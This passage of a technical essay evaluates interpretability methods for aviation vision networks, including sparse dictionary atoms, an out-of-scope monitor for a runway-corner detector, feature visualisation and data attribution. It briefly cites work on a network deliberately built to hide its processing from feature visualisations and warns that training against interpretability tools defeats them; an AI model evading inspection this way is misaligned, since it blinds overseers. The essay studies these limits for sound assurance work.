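The simplest internal feature to check is a single neuron, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. In a study by Mu and Andreas, 31 per cent of neurons responded to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined the whole range of activations and put the share at about 85 per cent, so checking only the images that activate each neuron most strongly understates how common this is.

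The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. A layer of 384 neurons can hold only 384 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

A layer with two neurons might represent three features. A runway edge produces the activations $(1, 0)$, haze produces $(0, 1)$, and the threshold marking, the painted stripes at the start of a runway, produces $(0.6, 0.8)$. The second neuron activates strongly for both haze and threshold markings, so the images that activate it most would mix the two. A developer might conclude that the network confuses threshold markings with haze, although the two features have different directions.

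### Splitting activations into atoms

Sparse decomposition looks for the directions themselves, which are called atoms. It describes the activations $z$ for one part of an image as a sum of a few atoms $d_j$, each multiplied by a strength $x_j$:

$$z \approx x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots + x_m d_m, \qquad \text{with most } x_j = 0$$

The example shows why most strengths have to be zero. The activations $(0.6, 0.8)$ could come from 0.6 of a runway edge plus 0.8 of haze, or from one threshold marking. If the sum can contain only one atom, only the threshold marking gives those activations exactly.

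K-SVD, the algorithm that Valentin and colleagues use, finds atoms and strengths together by trying to solve

$$\min_{D,\,X}\ \lVert Z - DX \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p \rVert_0 \le k \ \text{ for every } p$$

Each column of $Z$ holds the activations for one part of an image, each column of $D$ is an atom, and the column $x_p$ of $X$ holds the strengths for column $p$ of $Z$. The first expression adds up the squared errors over all the activations, and $\lVert x_p \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero strengths. K-SVD searches for the dictionary of atoms that reproduces the activations most closely while using at most $k$ atoms for each column.

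An exact solution is out of reach for large datasets, so K-SVD alternates between two steps:

1. It keeps the atoms fixed and finds the strengths. For each column, it picks the atom that matches best, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats this with the remainder until it has used $k$ atoms.
2. It improves the atoms one at a time. It takes the columns that use an atom, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the single direction that best fits what is left.

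A sparse autoencoder is a newer method for the same problem. This small network computes the strengths in one pass and multiplies them by the atoms, which are weights learned by gradient descent. This scales better than a separate search for each input (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) made K-SVD fast enough for millions of samples and compared the two methods on DINOv2-B, a general-purpose vision transformer. K-SVD reproduced 82 per cent of the variance in the activations and the sparse autoencoder 79 per cent, but the autoencoder's individual atoms were better at predicting image classes. Most research on whether atoms are reliable concerns sparse autoencoders, and the similar variance scores make it relevant to K-SVD too.

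### A network that always finds four corners

The landing network was trained on LARDv2, a public dataset of synthetic images of runways seen from the approach path. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes about 110,000 images covering 260 airports, with half of the airports used for training and half for testing. The images come from three programs that use satellite photographs (Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). A shared file gives the aircraft's position and orientation, so each program can draw the same view. Valentin and colleagues used all the sources except Flight Simulator.

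They started from DINOv2-S, a smaller version of DINOv2-B, and trained it further on crops that contain the runway. The network divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 16 × 16 patches and computes 384 activations for each patch $p$, its embedding $z_p$. For each corner $k$, the output layer multiplies every embedding by the same learned weights $w_k$, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and averages the patch centres $c_p$ according to these shares:

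$$\alpha_{pk} = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot z_p)}{\sum_q \exp(w_k \cdot z_q)}, \qquad \text{corner}_k = \sum_p \alpha_{pk}\, c_p$$

This layer has only 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights, so nearly all of the runway recognition has to happen in the embeddings. The shares always add up to 1, so the network returns four corners for any picture, including one of a forest.

From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres. The network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels, but the mean was 4.4 because a minority of difficult images, such as those with a partly hidden runway, produced much larger errors.

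The researchers then fitted a dictionary of 512 atoms to about 237,000 embeddings from the test images, using at most eight atoms for each embedding. From each image, they took one summary embedding and the embeddings of the four patches with the largest shares. Without this selection, background patches would have dominated the dictionary, because they outnumber runway patches by almost a hundred to one. The atoms reproduced more than 90 per cent of the variance in a held-out batch of the selected embeddings.

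### Contentful and stylistic atoms

Valentin and colleagues want to know whether the network relies on the runway or on the look of a particular image source. They call an atom contentful if it is active about equally often in all four sources, and stylistic if it is concentrated in some of them. Let $p_j^s$ be the fraction of patches from source $s$ in which atom $j$ is active. The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the four rates divided by their mean:

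$$CV_j = \frac{\operatorname{std}_s(p_j^s)}{\operatorname{mean}_s(p_j^s)}$$

Four invented atoms show how the measure behaves:

| What the atom responds to | X-Plane | Google Earth | ArcGIS | Bing Maps | $CV$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold marking | 2.0% | 2.1% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| Road beside the runway | 3.0% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.02 |
| Grain of satellite photographs | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.58 |
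| X-Plane's drawing of grass | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.73 |

The researchers set the cutoff at the median, so half of the atoms count as contentful by construction. A network that had learned almost nothing except the appearance of its image sources would still have 256 contentful atoms out of 512. Whether the satellite grain in the table counts as contentful depends on how uneven the other atoms are.

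The rule has an advantage over a list of operating parameters because nobody has to name the features in advance. But it separates the appearance of the images from the scene they depict, not the runway from its surroundings. The road in the table counts as contentful because all four sources show the same airports. A network that located runways by the roads beside them would pass this check, and so would an aircraft detector that relied on helipads if every image source showed them.

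A related weakness, which Valentin and colleagues acknowledge, is that an atom for clear skies will count as contentful if all four sources show clear skies. LARDv2 does contain only images of optimal weather. Some of the four sources are also similar to each other. When Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on one source at a time, the ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors behaved alike and worked reasonably well on each other's images, while the X-Plane detector did poorly on every other source.

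### What the 82 per cent measures

To estimate how much the output layer relies on an atom, Valentin and colleagues compute

$$\text{score}_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert \times \operatorname{mean}\lvert x_j \rvert$$

$W$ contains the weights for the four corners, so the first factor is large if the output layer weights the atom's direction heavily. The second factor is the atom's average strength over all patches, counting zero where it is inactive. Contentful atoms accounted for 82 per cent of the total score, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over five training runs.

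The 82 per cent looks clearly higher than the 50 per cent we would expect if reliance were unrelated to evenness, but part of it may arise because both measures depend on how often an atom is active. Suppose the output layer gives two atoms equal weight, and both are equally strong when active. One is active in 10 per cent of patches on average and the other in 1 per cent, and both rates vary between sources with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The common atom has a $CV$ of 0.1 and the rare one a $CV$ of 1, so the common atom is more likely to count as contentful. It also gets ten times the score, or 91 per cent of the total for the two, despite their equal weights. Recomputing the figure with random weights in place of $W$ would show how large this effect is, but the researchers report no such control.

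An atom can also have a high score but no effect. Adding the same number to $w_k \cdot z_p$ for every patch leaves the shares unchanged, so a haze atom that is equally strong across the image cannot move the corners. To measure the effect, the researchers would have to remove each atom and see how far the corners move, which they leave for future work.

The most informative test in the study is a second network with the same design, which started from random weights instead of DINOv2-S:

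| | Started from DINOv2-S | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, training images | 1.6 pixels | 1.7 pixels |
| Mean error, test images | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |
| Median error, test images | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Reliance on contentful atoms | 82% ± 5 | 80% ± 4 |

The second network's test errors are almost 70 per cent larger, yet its reliance figure is nearly the same. Valentin and colleagues conclude that the figure cannot explain the difference in performance. They also suggest that both networks do well on test images because they focus on contentful atoms. This explanation is hard to accept without a third network that does badly and has a low reliance figure. An assessor who saw only the 80 per cent reliance figure could not tell that the second network generalises worse.

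### Eight atoms on display

The researchers also show the patches where individual atoms have the highest strengths, which is a dataset search with $x_j$ as the target quantity. The contentful atoms respond to threshold markings, edges of tarmac and the horizon, and the stylistic ones to textures and rendering artefacts. An assessor can judge these pictures without following the mathematics. But the figure shows only eight of the 512 atoms, and the researchers call the selection "slightly curated". A random sample from each half would be better evidence, because it would show how often the labels are wrong.

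Vision transformers make these pictures harder to interpret, because each layer mixes information between patches. The patch where an atom is strongest may not contain what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found a feature in CLIP that needed both spilled pills and a frowning face, but was strongest on a patch of the floor. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer and found this mismatch in about 14 per cent at layer 22, and in few at early layers. Valentin and colleagues decompose embeddings from the end of their network, after the most mixing, so an atom whose top patches show grass might be responding to a nearby runway.

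Han and colleagues therefore trace each activation back to the input patches that contributed to it. To test the result, they added patches to a blank image, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the feature became active again. It recovered faster in this order than when they started with the patches where the feature was strongest. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) proposes changing a feature's strength and then reconstructing an image from the altered activations to show the developer what the feature contributes.

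### A monitor that checks 34 atoms

Atoms could also be useful in flight. Valentin and colleagues call an image "out of model scope" if the network's embeddings lack the features that its output layer relies on, in which case the system should discard the predicted corners. To detect this, they average the embeddings according to the shares $\alpha_{pk}$ and decompose the average into at most eight atoms. They then set $a_j$ to 1 if atom $j$ is among them and to 0 if it is not, and compute the probability that the image is usable:

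$$\hat{p} = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Bigr), \qquad b \le 0,\ \ \beta_j \ge 0$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Because no $\beta_j$ is negative, an active atom can only raise the probability. With $b = -2$ and three active atoms, each with a weight of 1.5, the probability is 0.92, and with no active atoms it is 0.12. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero. At the setting the researchers highlight, about 34 of the 512 atoms kept nonzero weights, and 78 per cent of those were contentful.

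The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, which means it scores a randomly chosen usable image higher than a randomly chosen unusable one 96% of the time. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1. An operator cannot work out how many false alarms to expect from the AUROC alone, because that depends on the threshold.

More importantly, the unusable images were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. The experiment therefore shows that the atoms can be used to detect whether the corners are missing. A landing system needs a warning more when the runway is in view but the network misplaces the corners, for example because snow covers the markings. The test images with large errors might include such cases, but the researchers report no monitor results for them. They also do not compare the monitor with a simpler one on the same crops, such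 as a measure of how widely the shares $\alpha_{pk}$ are spread over the image.

Even so, when this monitor rejects an image, an engineer can list the missing atoms and look at the patches that usually activate them. A detector's confidence score provides no such detail when it falls to 0.3. Valentin and colleagues want to offer this kind of evidence to EASA, whose guidance also covers a network's internal representation. Atoms can be even more useful when the network's answer is correct. A developer can't tell from a helicopter confidence of 0.95 whether a helipad contributed to it, but one who found an atom for helipad markings could check how much weight the output layer gives that atom.

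### Would another run find the same atoms?

The engineer's list is only meaningful if the atoms belong to the network and were not produced by chance in one run of the algorithm. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to DINOv2 several times, changing only the random seed. They matched the atoms of each pair of runs one to one and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. They took this to mean that roughly half of the atoms were replaced between runs, although it could also mean that most atoms changed moderately. Older methods, such as variants of non-negative matrix factorisation, were more stable but reproduced the activations less closely.

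Their proposed solution restricts each atom to be at or near a weighted average of real data points, and they report much better agreement between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this agreement comes from the starting point, because every run began with the same atoms. They repeated the experiment on DINOv2 and measured the average cosine distance between matched atoms, where 0 means identical. It was 0.433 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts, 0.243 for the restricted version, and only 0.068 for ordinary autoencoders that all started from the same atoms. Their vision experiment used only pictures of rabbits, but the comparison is convincing evidence that runs can agree because they share a starting point rather than because of the data.

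K-SVD has a related problem. In their 2025 paper, Valentin and colleagues applied it to a language model and found many pairs of atoms that were almost parallel. They cite a condition under which an algorithm is guaranteed to find the right strengths for a given dictionary:

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. With eight atoms per embedding, as in the landing study, $\mu$ has to be below 1/15, or about 0.067. If two atoms are almost parallel, $\mu$ is close to 1 and the guarantee covers at most one atom per embedding. The algorithm may still find the right strengths, but nothing guarantees it.

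Near-duplicate atoms could distort the labels in the landing study. If the network has learned one general feature for runway edges, K-SVD might split it into two similar atoms, one slightly closer to the edges in X-Plane and the other to those in satellite photographs. Each would be active mainly in some of the sources, so both would count as stylistic. The monitor might also report one as missing when the other had taken its place. Valentin and colleagues leave stability across training runs for future work. Their 82 per cent varied little between runs, but it is a total over hundreds of atoms and could stay the same even if the individual atoms changed.

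### Do atoms match what the network computes?

Reproducing the activations well is weak evidence that the atoms are right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four types of sparse autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

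This is a serious limitation for checking data, where the interesting fault may affect one image in a thousand. K-SVD also minimises the total squared error, and using an atom for a rare feature reduces that error very little. The 90 per cent in the landing study is higher than 71 per cent, but it would hardly change if the dictionary lacked an atom for an unusual runway marking.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping the atoms close to random directions. Automatically written descriptions matched these atoms almost as well as they matched normally trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. As with the random combinations of BERT's numbers, a plausible description does not prove that a direction has any meaning within the network.

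Changing an atom and observing the output is a stricter test. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines a model that receives galaxy images and a map of where software has detected objects. Shifting only the map by 25 pixels reduced the model's estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79 per cent. Kendiukhov then tried to restore the correct estimate by changing the model's activations along directions from 15 sparse dictionaries. These changes undid between 26 and 75 per cent of the error, and changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18 percentage points. Thirteen of the 15 dictionaries did worse than a much simpler direction, the average activations with the correct map minus the average with the shifted one.

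Other results are more favourable. In *SALVE* (2025), features from a vision transformer were specific to particular classes, and heatmaps for two of them highlighted a church and a spaniel. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that changing such features reliably steers the pictures a diffusion model generates. So at least some features correspond to something the network uses, though these examples do not show what proportion do.

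Kendiukhov's simple method looks like the better choice for a developer who already suspects a particular feature. To test for helipads, the developer could average the detector's activations over photographs with a helipad marking, average them again over photographs that match except for the marking, and subtract one average from the other. A dictionary is more useful before anyone has thought of helipads. The developer could look through its atoms for suspicious features, then test each one with photographs chosen for the purpose.

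## From a revealing image to a verified fault in the data

Suppose a developer maximises an aircraft detector's helicopter confidence, and several of the generated images show what looks like the painted H of a helipad beside the rotor. It is tempting to conclude that the training data are faulty because they contain no photographs of empty helipads. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The H raises the helicopter confidence and did not come from the regulariser or the starting noise.
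2. The shape is a helipad marking and not, for example, a pair of landing skids joined by a cross tube.
3. The detector also responds to helipad markings in images from a real camera.
4. It learned this response from the training data.
5. Its specification rules the response out.

If each of five premises is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 59 per cent likely. A developer can therefore find every step convincing and still have a fair chance of being wrong.

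In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort methods for studying networks by how much confidence they give. Correlational methods, such as looking at maximally activating examples, give little, and methods backed by causal tests give more. They think low confidence is enough for debugging, where the aim is to form hypotheses, but not for deciding whether to deploy a system. The H is a hypothesis of this kind, and most of the work goes into checking it.

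### The image and its reader

The developer can first paint over the H in the generated image and run the image through the detector again. If the confidence barely changes, the H contributed little. Repeating the generation also helps, because an H that appears in 9 of 60 runs, under more than one regulariser, is unlikely to be a leftover from one patch of noise. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018) describes work that generated hundreds of images and clustered them to see how variations in the algorithm affected the result.

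Repetition does not help if the network handles generated images differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that an adversary can build such a network by sending the two kinds of input along different internal paths, so that the generated images reveal nothing about how the network processes photographs. The paper also looks for a similar separation in ordinary networks by comparing the activations that generated images and photographs cause in each layer. It finds that these networks process the two differently, and concludes that generated images do not explain how networks process photographs.

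Some features found with generated images clearly carry over to real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues used generated images to find the bird-feeder shortcut, and real photographs of feeders then fooled four classifiers. But 60 consistent images establish only what raises the score of generated images.

The person interpreting the images is another source of error. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* notes that it is often unclear which feature of a photograph makes a unit respond, and generated images are usually harder to read than photographs. Someone who has been thinking about helipads will probably see an H where someone else sees skids. The developer should mix the images with ones generated for other classes, show them to at least two people who do not know the hypothesis, and ask them to write down what they see.

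*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) describes a stricter test. Participants saw generated images or photographs that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They did well above chance after seeing generated images and even better after seeing photographs. So people can learn something true about a network from generated images, but a developer who has suitable photographs should show those as well.

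A developer could run a small version of this test. The reader studies the generated images, then looks at 20 pairs of photographs without helicopters and tries to pick the one in each pair that gets the higher helicopter confidence. Someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

### Inserting and removing the marking

To find out whether the detector responds to markings in camera images, the developer can change the marking and leave everything else alone. The following averages are invented:

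| | No marking | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| No helicopter | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Helicopter | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Inserting a marking into photographs of empty ground raises the detector's confidence from 0.03 to 0.62. This is above the detection threshold of 0.5, so the detector reports helicopters that do not exist. A developer who only removed markings from photographs of helicopters could miss this effect, because the confidence falls only from 0.96 to 0.90 when the helicopter alone is enough for a high score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same difficulty inside networks, where disabling one component may change nothing because another takes over.

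Removal is nevertheless the more common test, perhaps because it is easy to automate. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies it to ImageNet by leaving out one image patch at a time and measuring how much the prediction depends on patches outside the object. A marking that covers four patches could escape this test, since three remain whenever one is left out. Cima and colleagues slide a rectangle of the average image colour over a photograph of a helicopter and record the probability the network assigns to "helicopter". It stays between 0.91 and 1.00 in the three pictures they show, so a single rectangle seems to have left the network plenty of evidence.

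Edited photographs can also mislead, because a pasted marking has sharp edges and a slightly different texture from the ground around it. As a control, the developer should paste a white square of the same size the same way. If the square raises the detector's confidence as much as the H does, the detector is responding to the pasting or to any bright painted shape. The most convincing test is to fly over real empty helipads.

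*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) warns that an explanation checked only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends tests that keep the supposed mechanism in place and break the competing shortcuts. Photographs with unfamiliar combinations, showing the marking without the helicopter or the helicopter without the marking, do this.

If photographs of real empty helipads do cause false alarms, the developer no longer needs the premises about the generated image. The detector has the fault even if that image showed skids all along. A misread image can therefore still lead to a real discovery, which is a good reason to move to real photographs early instead of arguing about what the generated image shows.

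### Where the response came from, and whether it is wrong

The next step is to count how often the suspect feature appears with and without the object. In the earlier example, 80 of 1,000 helicopter photographs show a helipad marking. If none of the 9,000 photographs without helicopters shows one, the marking predicts a helicopter perfectly in this dataset, and the network could have learned to rely on it. If 2,000 of them show empty helipads, the marking is a poor predictor, so training probably didn't teach the network to rely on it, and the developer should look for another cause.

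One candidate, as with the reward models, is data from an earlier stage, such as a larger dataset that someone else used to train the network first. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates how a model would have performed without one stage of its training. The researchers compared these estimates with the performance of models they retrained without that stage, using photographs of faces, online comments and X-rays. They report that the method can identify the stage at which a spurious correlation arose.

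*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* compares networks with the same architecture, trained with and without labels, and finds that the training method also substantially affects how far they rely on such correlations. Counting therefore shows only that the data could have caused the response, and the developer has to change the data and retrain the network to confirm that they did.

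Whether the response is a fault depends on what the detector is supposed to do. A reader will probably object to a detector that relies on a brand logo and accept one that relies on blue sky around a distant helicopter, although either can cause errors. With a written requirement, developers don't have to judge features by how odd they look. One basis for the requirement could be Cima and colleagues' recommendation that developers confirm that a correct detection came mostly from the object and not its surroundings. For helipads, the requirement could state that adding or removing a landing marking must not change the detector's confidence by more than 0.05, and that the detector must not report an aircraft on an empty helipad. The detector in the table fails both conditions.

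### Can a clean result reject the null hypothesis?

The developer found something suspicious in this case, but probably more often the generated images will show only the expected rotors and tail booms. The developer will then want to use this as evidence that the data are sound.

Cima and colleagues treat the method as a test against the null hypothesis that the network uses the datasets in a way that does not match the operational space. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to gather enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. If the null hypothesis were that the data are fine, a developer who generated two blurry images and saw nothing wrong would have no reason to reject it, and could carry on.

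CoDANN II does not say how much evidence is enough. By the usual standard, a clean result rejects the null hypothesis if it would occur at most 5 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is true. Suppose a fault would visibly appear in a fraction $p$ of optimisation runs. The probability that $n$ independent runs all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result:

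$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 60 clean images, $p_{\max}$ is 4.9 per cent, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that artefacts appear in fewer than about 5 per cent of runs with these settings.

This is weaker than it sounds. If readers recognise an artefact only half the time, the bound on how often one is present doubles to 9.7 per cent. If the 60 images are spread evenly over three targets, each target has only 20 images and a bound of 14 per cent.

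A more serious problem is that the percentage is a share of optimisation runs, not of flights. A set of 60 runs would miss a logo that appears in 1 per cent of runs more often than not, yet a third of the helicopters in the region might carry it. A pattern of static might appear in every run but never in front of a camera. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mistake, measuring one quantity and making a claim about another, among the common failures of interpretability research.

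The same arithmetic does apply to flights if the images come from flights. If the developer collects 60 independent frames of empty helipads from ordinary flights, and the detector reports no helicopter in any of them, its false-alarm rate on empty helipads is below 4.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. However, someone must first think of testing the detector on empty helipads.

Some faults also have a $p$ of zero. For example, a method that fixes the average brightness cannot reveal reliance on Minsky's darker prints. The null hypothesis in CoDANN II covers every kind of mismatch, including those the method cannot reveal, so a clean result does not justify rejecting it, only the much narrower hypothesis that a visible artefact appears in more than 5 per cent of runs.

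A clean result still makes a fault less likely. Suppose the developer puts the probability of a fault at 20 per cent beforehand. If the procedure would reveal such a fault half the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to 11 per cent. If it would reveal the fault 95 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 1 per cent. The size of the drop depends mainly on this detection rate, which researchers can estimate only by planting faults and measuring what share of them people find.

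### Rules fixed before anyone looks

Cima and colleagues warn about confirmation bias, the tendency to search for and interpret information in ways that support existing beliefs. The danger is greater here than in ordinary testing because a developer can generate as many images as they like by changing the settings.

The bias can work in either direction. If a reader wrongly sees an artefact in 2 per cent of clean images, the probability of at least one such mistake among 60 clean images is 70 per cent, so an auditor who wants to find a fault will usually have a picture to show. A developer who wants approval has the opposite incentive. If one regulariser produces logos and another does not, the developer can easily decide that the first was badly tuned, and nobody outside the company will see the logos.

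The remedy is for the developer to write down the rules before generating any images. The rules should cover the targets, regularisers, random seeds and number of runs, who reads the images, what counts as an artefact, and what happens after a finding. The developer should also keep every image, including the ugly ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends borrowing the practice of setting rules in advance, called pre-registration, from psychology, which adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate.

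The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Many methods for interpreting networks have the same weakness and produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Cima and colleagues make the related demand that heatmaps look different for trained and untrained networks.

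This suggests a control for the helipad. The developer generates 60 images from the trained detector and 60 from each of $B$ networks with the same design and random weights. Readers who do not know which is which count the images with an H. If $m$ of the random networks have at least as high a count as the trained detector, then

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

With 20 random networks and $m = 0$, this is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Passing is a low bar, as the paper says of such comparisons, because it shows only that the H is related to training in some way. Detectors trained without the 80 helipad photographs would be a better control but would take far more resources.

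*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its strict rules, which would hinder a developer who is still looking for ideas. The developer can try any settings at first, as long as the test of the resulting hypothesis uses new seeds and new photographs. *EvalRx* (2026), a system that diagnoses and repairs AI models, similarly freezes its hypothesis about the cause of a failure before testing it on held-out data. The hypothesis also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about a network's workings be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "The detector has learned context" meets none of these conditions, but "an empty helipad raises the helicopter confidence above 0.5" is falsifiable and predictive, and another laboratory can check whether it is reproducible.

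### Tracing a response to training examples

Data attribution approaches the question from the other end. It starts with one output and estimates which training examples caused it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define the problem as predicting what would have happened with different data. Give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the dataset and 0 if it is not. Let $f(w)$ be the quantity of interest after training with those weights, such as the helicopter confidence for a photograph of an empty helipad. Computing $f$ for a new dataset means training a new network, so most methods use a linear approximation around the full dataset:

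$$\hat f(w) = f(1,\dots,1) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

The derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$ is the influence of example $i$. If it is 0.002 for a photograph, the formula predicts that removing the photograph lowers the confidence by 0.002.

Earlier methods could only approximate this derivative for large networks. Ilyas and Engstrom compute it exactly by working backwards through the whole training run. They tested their method on a small image classifier by removing random sets of 1 per cent of the training images, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

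Tracing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, so tracing 100 false alarms would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. The method also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the weights have smooth effects, and many standard procedures need modification to meet this condition.

It is also less clear how well it would do on the helipads. A random 1 per cent of the data contains, on average, fewer than one of the 80 helipad photographs, so the experiment does not test the removal of all 80 together. Removing any one of them might lower the model's confidence for an empty helipad by only 0.001, because the model can learn the same thing from the other 79. The formula would then predict a fall of 0.08 for all 80, but the real fall could be 0.6. Ilyas and Engstrom do report that accuracy declines as they remove more data. *Elucidating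 the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant examples lower the performance of attribution methods for language models.

Even the true effect of a training example is hard to measure, because two training runs on identical data produce different networks. *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over this randomness by using 50 random seeds. For each seed, it trained a small language model once on all the data and once without each of 50 examples, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the seed and the order of the data, so their method describes one particular network. This suits a developer who has to certify that network, but repairing a fault involves training a new one.

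Methods that need less computation look for training examples that produce internal activations similar to those behind the output. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey, says that these methods find related data effectively but do not establish that the data caused the output. Similarly, when developers look for dataset images that put a detector in a state like the one behind a false alarm, the images they find may not have caused it.

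A list of influential photographs does not show what made them influential, which could be the marking, the tarmac or the helicopter. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, whose method exposed the red squares on the sheep, narrows this down to regions of the training images. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) does something similar for models that answer questions about pictures. It compares one correct answer with one incorrect one, and the training examples behind the incorrect answer shared a conspicuous feature that pointed to that answer. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, but it would be useful to compare a false alarm on a helipad with a correct detection nearby in the same way.

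*Understanding AI from the Inside* objects that attribution credits behaviour entirely to the data and ignores what the network computes. A more important limitation for checking data is that attribution needs an output to start from. Nobody will trace the detector's response to an empty helipad until someone thinks of testing one, which generated images can suggest. Attribution can then identify the 80 photographs of occupied helipads, but it can't identify photographs that aren't in the data, so a person still has to notice that empty helipads are missing.

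### Repairing the data and checking the repair

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions curating safer datasets as one use of attribution. The simplest repair here would be to delete the 80 photographs, but that would leave the detector with no examples of helicopters on helipads, and it might start to miss them. Collecting photographs of empty helipads is slower but adds the examples the dataset lacks. If 95 per cent of the helipads the camera captures in flight are empty, the 80 occupied ones should be accompanied by 1,520 empty ones.

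A developer who cannot get that many can give the available ones more weight in training. This departs from CoDANN II's sampling assumption, which also covers the training set. But the Hoeffding bound depends only on a fair test set, so reweighting the training data doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The developer does need a new test set with helipads in their natural proportion, because the old one came from the same photographers and contains no empty helipads.

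Retraining produces a new network, which must be verified and implemented again. CoDANN II lists retraining after an aircraft type is certified among the topics it does not address. Because training is random, the fault may also disappear by luck. To check for this, the developer can train five detectors on the old data and five on the new. If all five old ones report helicopters on empty helipads and none of the new ones does, luck is an unlikely explanation, because dividing the ten detectors at random would produce that split only once in 252 times.

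The developer should then verify the repair with a different technique from the one used to make it. Shah and colleagues warn that training against an interpretability method makes the method untrustworthy for assurance. Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier illustrates the reverse problem, since retraining on fooling images did not make it harder to fool. Each kind of repair can go wrong in its own way:

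| Repair | How it could fail unnoticed | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Train on generated images of an H, labelled "no aircraft" | The H disappears from new generated images, but real helipads still cause false alarms | Photographs of real empty helipads |
| Paste markings into photographs of empty ground | The network learns to recognise the pasted edges | Photographs without any editing |
| Remove the photographs that attribution lists | Similar photographs that were not on the list teach the same response | Insertion tests |
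| Add photographs of empty helipads | All of them come from two airfields in summer | Helipads elsewhere, and new generated images |

*EvalRx* distinguishes four reasons an attempted repair can fail. The pattern may not hold on new data, the supposed cause may be wrong, the repair may not work, or it may harm cases that were correct before. A developer who records only that the repair failed will not know whether to collect more photographs or go back to the generated images. The paper reports a weakness in its own experiments, which used the same held-back data to test hypotheses and to choose between repairs because there was too little data to divide further. An aircraft developer with enough photographs should keep a separate set for the final check.

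To check whether a repair has done harm, the developer has to run the old and new detectors on the same photographs. Suppose that among 2,000 of them, the new detector corrects 40 mistakes and makes 12 new ones, raising accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. If the 40 were false alarms on empty helipads and 10 of the 12 are missed helicopters taking off from helipads, the new detector misses aircraft that the old one detected, and the developer should reject the repair.

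## How reliable the methods are when the right answer is known

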